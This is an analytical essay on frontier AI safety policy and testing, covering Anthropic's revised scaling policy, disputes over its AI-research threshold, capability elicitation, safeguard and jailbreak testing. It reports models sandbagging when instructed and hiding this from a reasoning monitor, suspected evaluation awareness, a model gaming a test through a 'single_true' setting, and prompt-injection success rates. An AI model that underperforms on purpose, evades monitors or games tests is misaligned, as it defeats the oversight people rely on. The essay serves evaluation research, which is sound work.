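### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked more like a gate, backed by the company's pledge to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) let a model go ahead if the company showed that the model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, and otherwise required stronger safeguards first.

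Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps capability thresholds but now ties each one to a recommendation for the whole industry, usually that a developer make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to follow these recommendations but says it cannot commit to them unilaterally. In risk reports due every three to six months, it assesses the absolute risk that remains from each threat. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rival models are dangerous anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

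Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

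Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found lists of required controls too rigid for models that do not exist yet. It had already stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, because such tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early.

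Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions allowed for the possibility that competitors would not make similar commitments. Many readers nevertheless thought the company had committed itself irrevocably.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely felt let down and believe that it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The essay also raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. This objection is hard to answer because a promise to pause is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, as it does when competition is strong.

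Mythos Preview is the best evidence for relying on judgment. Anthropic withheld it from general release, largely because of its hacking capabilities, and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. The scaling policy did not require this, so a company that followed only the policy's thresholds could have released the model to everyone. However, the decision depended on Anthropic's willingness to limit access, and different management might have chosen otherwise.

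Judgment also has to rest on good arguments, and Anthropic's have not always been good enough. Anthropic explained its reasoning in its February 2026 risk report in enough detail for METR to criticise it. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

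Anthropic argues more convincingly about how to measure risk than about whether the result should bind it. It could have replaced rigid tests with reasoned estimates and still named a level of risk at which it would stop.

### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

Developers sometimes tighten their safeguards before they know that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage rather than rely on that judgment alone.

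Acting on a small probability that a model has crossed a risk threshold makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *L* the expected loss if it has crossed and the developer does nothing, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C/L*. For example, if the safeguards cost €10 million and the expected loss is €1 billion, the developer should act as soon as the probability exceeds 1%. Waiting until it passed 50% would be much too late. A test that finds no dangerous capability doesn't reduce the probability to zero, because the evaluators may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

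The standard can be too easy to trigger, since developers can rule out little about a new model with certainty. It is also easy to apply unevenly. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 40% chance that the model had reached CB-2. If developers published the probability at which they treat a threshold as crossed, outsiders could at least compare their decisions.

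A safety margin means acting while the model still seems to be below the threshold. The margin allows for the fact that models keep improving after the tests, through further training or better tools. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, measured by how far a model would have to scale before it became dangerous. Anthropic has since given an example of a year's progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective scale grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). At twice that pace, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about five months. Faster research therefore requires a larger margin or more frequent tests.

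Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and it considered the science too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. Evaluators now give informal estimates of how further development will affect a model's abilities. This is more honest than giving a precise number with little evidence, but it makes it harder to notice when the margin shrinks.

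Developers can build a margin into the safeguards too, as Anthropic did with the extra blocking by Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

Mowshowitz complained about missing numbers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number, but people still disagreed about it in November 2026.

The threshold has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial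 part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, which is harder than doubling each researcher's productivity. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace stays the same. A company could therefore owe half its progress to AI and still be below the threshold.

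Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR investigated the pace of progress inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a figure of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

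If that share is even roughly right, the automation requirement is easily met, and the remaining dispute is over whether the pace has doubled. METR cautioned that the index may overstate improvement in more open-ended work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster, but that further automation could increase the rate again. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

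Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers accelerate too.

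Members of METR were already more willing than Anthropic to say that a threshold might have been crossed. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

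On 9 November, four days after METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the card's conclusion that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic described the model's limitations and believed that using it internally did not double the company's overall research progress. In April, the company had faced a similar question when Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, and it attributed those gains to factors other than AI-assisted research. In the new card, Anthropic conceded that a lasting change of slope now fitted the data better than a one-time jump.

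On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that both documents can be accurate, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

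Mowshowitz rejects the card's conclusion, based on an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the trend, 32 gave 2 or more. On those figures, Anthropic could not confidently say that the pace was below double. Mowshowitz also thinks the limitations in the card look fairly easy to overcome.

Anthropic has a partial answer, because METR's estimate drew on a newer internal model, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of that model's predecessor. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay under the threshold. The difference between the versions fits that suspicion but doesn't show why the released version was weaker.

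Mowshowitz has the better argument about the standard of proof. The best estimate is slightly below 2, so it is reasonable to conclude that the threshold has probably not been crossed. But a crossing can't be ruled out, and a chance of around one in three is far too high to ignore when the possible harm is catastrophic. The separate verdict on Mythos 5.2 is also a little artificial, because the acceleration test concerns the pace of a company's research, which depends on a series of models and on how its staff use them.

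Anthropic continued to release models after meeting the threshold. Under the scaling policy, a risk report that covers a model at this level now needs outside review if Anthropic redacts important information from the public version. The conditional promises to delay can also apply. Anthropic's plans for this level include ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. On 30 November the company announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a proactive step and said that no incident had prompted it.

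## How do evaluators find the most a model can do?

A capability threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a model has reached it. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort to rule out such causes of failure, and it is never quite complete. OpenAI describes its results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different surrounding software could reveal more capability.

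Sometimes a faulty test keeps models' scores low. OpenAI stopped using one set of questions about AI research partly because some could not be solved under the test conditions. It also improved the grading of SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find software flaws, because errors in the public grader limited the score any model could reach.

### Refusals and the helpful-only model

Evaluators can correct a score for refusals, but the size of the correction depends on the method. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, for a raw score of 50%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves out the refused questions, which would raise the score to 71% (50 out of 70). This method assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which would give a ceiling of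 80%.

Testing a version that refuses less often can narrow the range of possible scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a biology model for approved organisations that has the same weights as Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions about practical know-how, while Astra refused 29.2%. It answered 78.3% correctly, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct, compared with 63% and 90% for Astra on the same questions. If the two versions differ only in what they refuse, their shared knowledge would score between about 78% and 85%, a range that still includes the expert benchmark of 80%.

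A helpful-only model should not refuse test questions, but it differs slightly from the original model and can perform worse. OpenAI compared Astra with a helpful-only version on three new tests related to biological design. The helpful-only version did better on two and worse on the third, scoring 0.35 against Astra's 0.40.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's. Weapons experts' doubts about the snapshot's scientific judgment helped Anthropic conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the possible gap between the snapshot and the released model modestly reduces its confidence.

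### Tools, time and repeated attempts

A model that can search the web, run code and delegate work to copies of itself can do things it could not do from memory. Even one setting can affect a comparison between models. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models compared with it had not.

Models also do better with more time to reason. In its card for the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number. If the curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, a determined user could probably get more out of the model by having it reason for longer. A flat curve suggests that something other than reasoning time is limiting the model's scores.

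Repeated attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, used ten long hacking scenarios, and Astra solved nine at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more attempts.

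The type of harm determines whether evaluators should credit a model's best attempt or its average. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked and can discard the failures. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover a mistake, and then may not know which step caused it. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI takes the model's most common answer over many attempts, so the model gets no credit for a lucky guess.

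A model may also do better when it can study earlier work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a biological design problem under two conditions. In the first, the model had a two-hour limit on tool use. In the second, it had a 24-hour limit and eight graded reports by an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 scored higher on every measure in the second condition, while earlier models had improved on all but one. Anthropic cannot compare the second set of results with those of its human participants, because they had no earlier reports to learn from.

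### Expert prompting and fine-tuning

People who understand biological weapons aren't necessarily skilled at prompting, so in one exercise Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models. The company still considers getting the most scientific help from a model difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of these models.

In another exercise, the company's science fellows needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. Better prompts and software corrected some of Mythos 5.1's errors, but it still produced few original ideas however hard people tried. A failure that persists after repeated attempts to fix it is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure on the first try.

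Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen kind of task, can bring out abilities that prompting does not. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can retrain such a model to remove its refusals and run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a skilled attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The trained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High capability threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance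 the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This test was far more demanding than running the unmodified model. But its conclusion depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The baseline for comparison with other open models also changes as new ones are released, so small additions can accumulate. The researchers could use only the training methods of 2025, while attackers can retrain the same weights with later methods.

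### Automated tests, experts and uplift trials

Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.1 combined automated tests with expert red teaming, and the two gave rather different impressions.

| Evidence | Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, automated | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80, a mark set by Anthropic |
| Virology questions with images, automated | 0.58 | 0.221, the average score of human experts |
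| Predictions about biological sequences, automated | Above the 90th percentile | 57 skilled people |
| Biology experts' ratings of uplift | Median of 2 | Scale from 0 to 4 |

Automated tests are easy to repeat, so evaluators can follow a trend across many models, but small differences between scores are unreliable. When Anthropic recently updated the software for the virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. A score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.221 is too large to explain in this way.

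Strict scoring helps explain the experts' low average. Each question has four to ten statements, and a respondent scores only by selecting all the true ones and no others. OpenAI uses questions from the same source but sets its pass mark at 31%, roughly the level that the top fifth of the experts reached. Astra scored well above that, with 55.8% before any correction for refusals.

On other tests, whether a model passes depends on how the company sets the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a prediction task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, though in different forms. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model does better than a simple use of a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. On OpenAI's version, the protein model scores 0.288, but the threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, so it fell short of OpenAI's threshold but would have passed one set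 Anthropic's way.

In the red teaming, experts developed scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated how much it had helped. A rating of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to one of the world's few leading experts. No expert gave it a 4. Biology experts who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse.

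The automated scores and the expert ratings can both be right. In an automated test, someone has already formulated the problem and knows how to recognise a good answer, whereas the experts had to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply. They found that the model made optimistic plans and guessed some figures, sometimes getting the order of magnitude wrong, but readily corrected itself when someone objected. Users who didn't know enough to object carried these errors forward, so the automated scores are a poor guide to how far a novice would get. The expert ratings are also limited, because they are the opinions of a small panel, and experts can only guess how someone without their training would fare.

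In the exercise with paired biologists, a capable model may have compensated for missing expertise. Five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much difference it made.

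An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by randomly assigning some of them to work without it. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but its biology results for Mythos 5.1 include no figures comparing people with and without the model.

The largest relevant trial used older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

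These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completing the whole set. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 clearly did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial cannot rule out that they helped a good deal.

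The laboratory trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, because recruiting and supervising participants takes months and developers now release new models faster than that. Results from uplift trials usually arrive too late for a release decision, and the automated scores that are available in time are a poor substitute for measuring human performance. OpenAI handles the delay by treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

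For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again judged the model to be below the higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Replacing a worn-out test

A test stops being informative when models reach its maximum score (saturation). It can also mislead when its answers leak into a model's training data (contamination). Astra's results on ExploitBench show both problems.

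ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each step towards taking control of the program, and the score combines its results over five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The attack was real, but because it depended on memory, it revealed less about whether Astra could exploit a flaw that nobody had yet described.

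OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. OpenAI reports that Astra took full control much more often than Sol, with far less computation. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran this test with the settings for vetted cybersecurity users, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. The set will also become outdated quickly, because later models may learn about the same flaws in training.

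Harder tests can stay useful for longer as models improve. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress. A model must take control of the target through the intended flaw, which prevents the kind of substitution that Astra made on ExploitBench. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4%, so later models have plenty of room to improve.

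Neither test shows whether a model can attack well-protected systems without help, which is central to OpenAI's Critical level. To test this, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and operating system, both hardened against attack. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. The experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

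After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

These trials are slow, and two targets are a small sample for a threshold that refers to many systems. Irregular tested more widely, and Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had given Astra web access, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet access, so the results may differ because of the elicitation as well as the choice of targets. OpenAI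 was right to rely on its own trials when it judged that Astra was Critical, because one confirmed success is stronger evidence about ability than many failures. Irregular's results are still useful for estimating how often such attacks work.

OpenAI found a different kind of leak in a biology test that asked the model to pick out the working designs from a group of five without telling it how many there were. Some snapshots inferred the answer from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired this test. It has also dropped a test that graded designs by another model's predictions, because a high score might only show that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

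The three replacement tests use unpublished laboratory results, which a model cannot have seen in training. Astra scored below OpenAI's marks on all three. OpenAI set those marks provisionally, with advice from 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. Because the tests are new and the marks are provisional, it is hard to say how close Astra came to the Critical level in biology. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the lower level, High, because models may already score as high as those tests allow.

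### Sandbagging

Besides refusing, a model could lower its score by giving wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an unintentional one.

OpenAI tested Astra's ability to underperform deliberately by instructing it to do so. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and Sol's fell by the same amount. A drop that large could move a model's score from above a threshold to below it.

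OpenAI then had a monitor, a separate AI model, read the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught almost all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it never caught Astra.

The first layer of the monitoring that OpenAI uses in its products also did badly, catching almost no sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, whichever model was answering and whatever its instructions. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

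These results show what Astra can do, not what it is inclined to do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and only mentioned that someone was reading its reasoning, Astra did not hide what it was doing. In another test, it failed to hide complex mathematical work from a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions. That suggests it can do only limited planning in secret, but choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes very little planning.

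The UK AI Security Institute staged a contest to test whether evaluators could detect models trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe how one team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising but still not dependable.

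Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know the most a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. But the method requires at least one correct solution, which evaluators may not have for the most advanced tasks.

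In 2026 the institute examined whether Astra has the abilities it would need to evade a monitor. Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, but did so much less reliably when the reasoning was longer. The institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition problems that take 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. It warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be inflated by problems Astra had seen in training. The institute had little time for the work and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

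Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 during internal use found no sandbagging, but the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. If Anthropic's monitors have the same blind spots as OpenAI's, this result is only weak evidence that the model did not sandbag.

### The conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra

When evaluators disagree about a model, they may not be able to tell whether the cause is the model or the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes one such disagreement. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biology tests for the High level and a little better overall on those for the Critical level. But Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements.

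Other outside evidence was closer to OpenAI's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed gains and losses, with no distinct step up in biological ability. SecureBio tested several configurations, including one without biological safeguards, and completed its final report 18 days after first getting access. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

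Mowshowitz suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and was less inclined to do well, which amounts to sandbagging, whether deliberate or not. This is one commentator's hypothesis, but it would explain why a generally stronger model improved so little in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI did find more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also sees possible signs of sandbagging in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of the UK AI Security Institute's work.

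There are more ordinary explanations than sandbagging. On two of the High-level tests, GPT-6 Astra may already have scored near the maximum, where scores can slip without any loss of ability. Sequitur may have measured skills that OpenAI's tests leave out, or used prompts and tools that suited the new model better. Sandbagging alone also doesn't explain why the model would hold back for OpenAI and SecureBio but do much better for Sequitur. Perhaps Sequitur's tasks looked less like tests, but nobody has shown that.

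Evaluators could narrow down the cause by exchanging methods and running both sets of tests on both models, with the same tools and number of attempts. This would reveal any difference in elicitation. OpenAI could also train a helpful-only version of each model on a few correct solutions and run its tests again. If scores rose much more for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, that would mean the original tests had missed some of Astra's ability, but it might not show whether the model had been holding back.

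OpenAI already applies its High safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, and modestly higher scores would not change that. But if its tests are missing a large improvement, OpenAI could fail to notice when a model reaches Critical, the next threshold. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra probably hasn't reached that level but is not confident.

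## How do evaluators find where safeguards give way?

Most people can use a dangerous model only with its safeguards in place, so evaluators attack those safeguards before release and measure how much effort it takes to get past them. As the earlier example of residual risk showed, a small difference in how often safeguards fail can put a model over its risk limit.

### Testing the layers separately and together

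Developers protect a model in layers, so an attack that gets past its refusal training may still be stopped by classifiers, account monitoring or access rules. The classifiers can have several stages. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to scan all traffic for signs of hacking. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. Account monitoring looks for patterns in what a user does over time, and OpenAI may restrict or ban an account based on those patterns.

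Evaluators test each layer alone because a strong layer can hide a weak one. Suppose refusal training lets through 5% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 2%. If the two layers fail independently, 0.1% of harmful requests get past both (0.05 × 0.02). If every request the classifiers miss also gets past the refusal training, 2% get past both, 20 times as many. A test of the whole product would show the combined rate but not which layer to repair. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

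Evaluators also test the layers together because one can interfere with another. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a coding agent against prompt injection, the cyber classifiers flagged so many requests that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of them. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hackers seems to have made users more vulnerable to prompt injection, which testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed.

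Account monitoring is hard to test before release because it depends on what real users do over time. It matters most where an attacker needs a lot of help. OpenAI expects this to be the case in biology, and is less worried about a single answer getting through. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. If every request had the remaining 17.1% chance of being answered, someone who needed 20 answers would have to send about 117 requests on average (20 ÷ 0.171). About 97 would be refused, which should give account monitoring plenty of evidence.

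### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results from before and after safeguards are added. The result before safeguards approximates the worst case, in which someone steals the weights, retrains the model or finds a jailbreak that works on everything. The result after safeguards indicates what an attacker can get from the product, but it is only a lower bound on the possible harm because testers cannot try every attack.

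The two results together lead to different decisions:

| | Refuses reliably with safeguards | Often helps despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | May be safe as a restricted service if the company protects the weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

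Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals, even though either a lack of such abilities or consistent refusal could be enough to argue that the model is safe. Their reason is that evaluations should also help people plan. Weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about the next one, and when a dangerous model has strong refusals, the security of its weights matters more. The gap between the two results measures how much the developer is relying on its safeguards.

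The table still depends on a risk limit. Bowen and colleagues applied the table to four models from 2024, using a chemistry test to estimate ability and 39 dangerous questions to measure compliance. GPT-4o helped with about half of the dangerous questions, and the other three models with 10–15%. If a score of 60% on the chemistry test was too high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. If scores up to 80% were acceptable, all four models could be released.

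At that time, companies rarely published both results. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, comes closer to doing so. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 took full control in more than half of the 41 test environments in ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws described earlier. With safeguards on, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker might get some useful work out of the model first.

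### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

The simplest way to attack a model is to replay known jailbreaks. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training. OpenAI ran the test without classifiers and recorded how often each model refused.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
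|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the attackers designed these prompts to defeat older models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's own scores are more informative, and they show that cybersecurity was its weakest subject.

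A model that resists every known jailbreak can still be vulnerable to a new one. Before Fable 5's release, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on it with single harmful requests about hacking, and none worked. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own jailbreak for such requests within a few hours. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are.

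Evaluators therefore also use attackers that adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI's automated attackers probe the model over several turns and change strategy as they go. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, again without classifiers.

How often attacks succeed in testing depends heavily on how good the attacker is. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company. With probes against prompt injection switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then made a stronger attacker by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, and 12.80% of its attempts succeeded against the same model. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well prepared, because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but plans to use it as its main coding test from now on. This is sensible, since a weak attacker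 would soon stop finding anything.

### The attacker's budget

A real attacker can keep trying, so a success rate per attempt can be misleadingly low. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes for that *n* only if all of them fail.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection hidden in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so *p* fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

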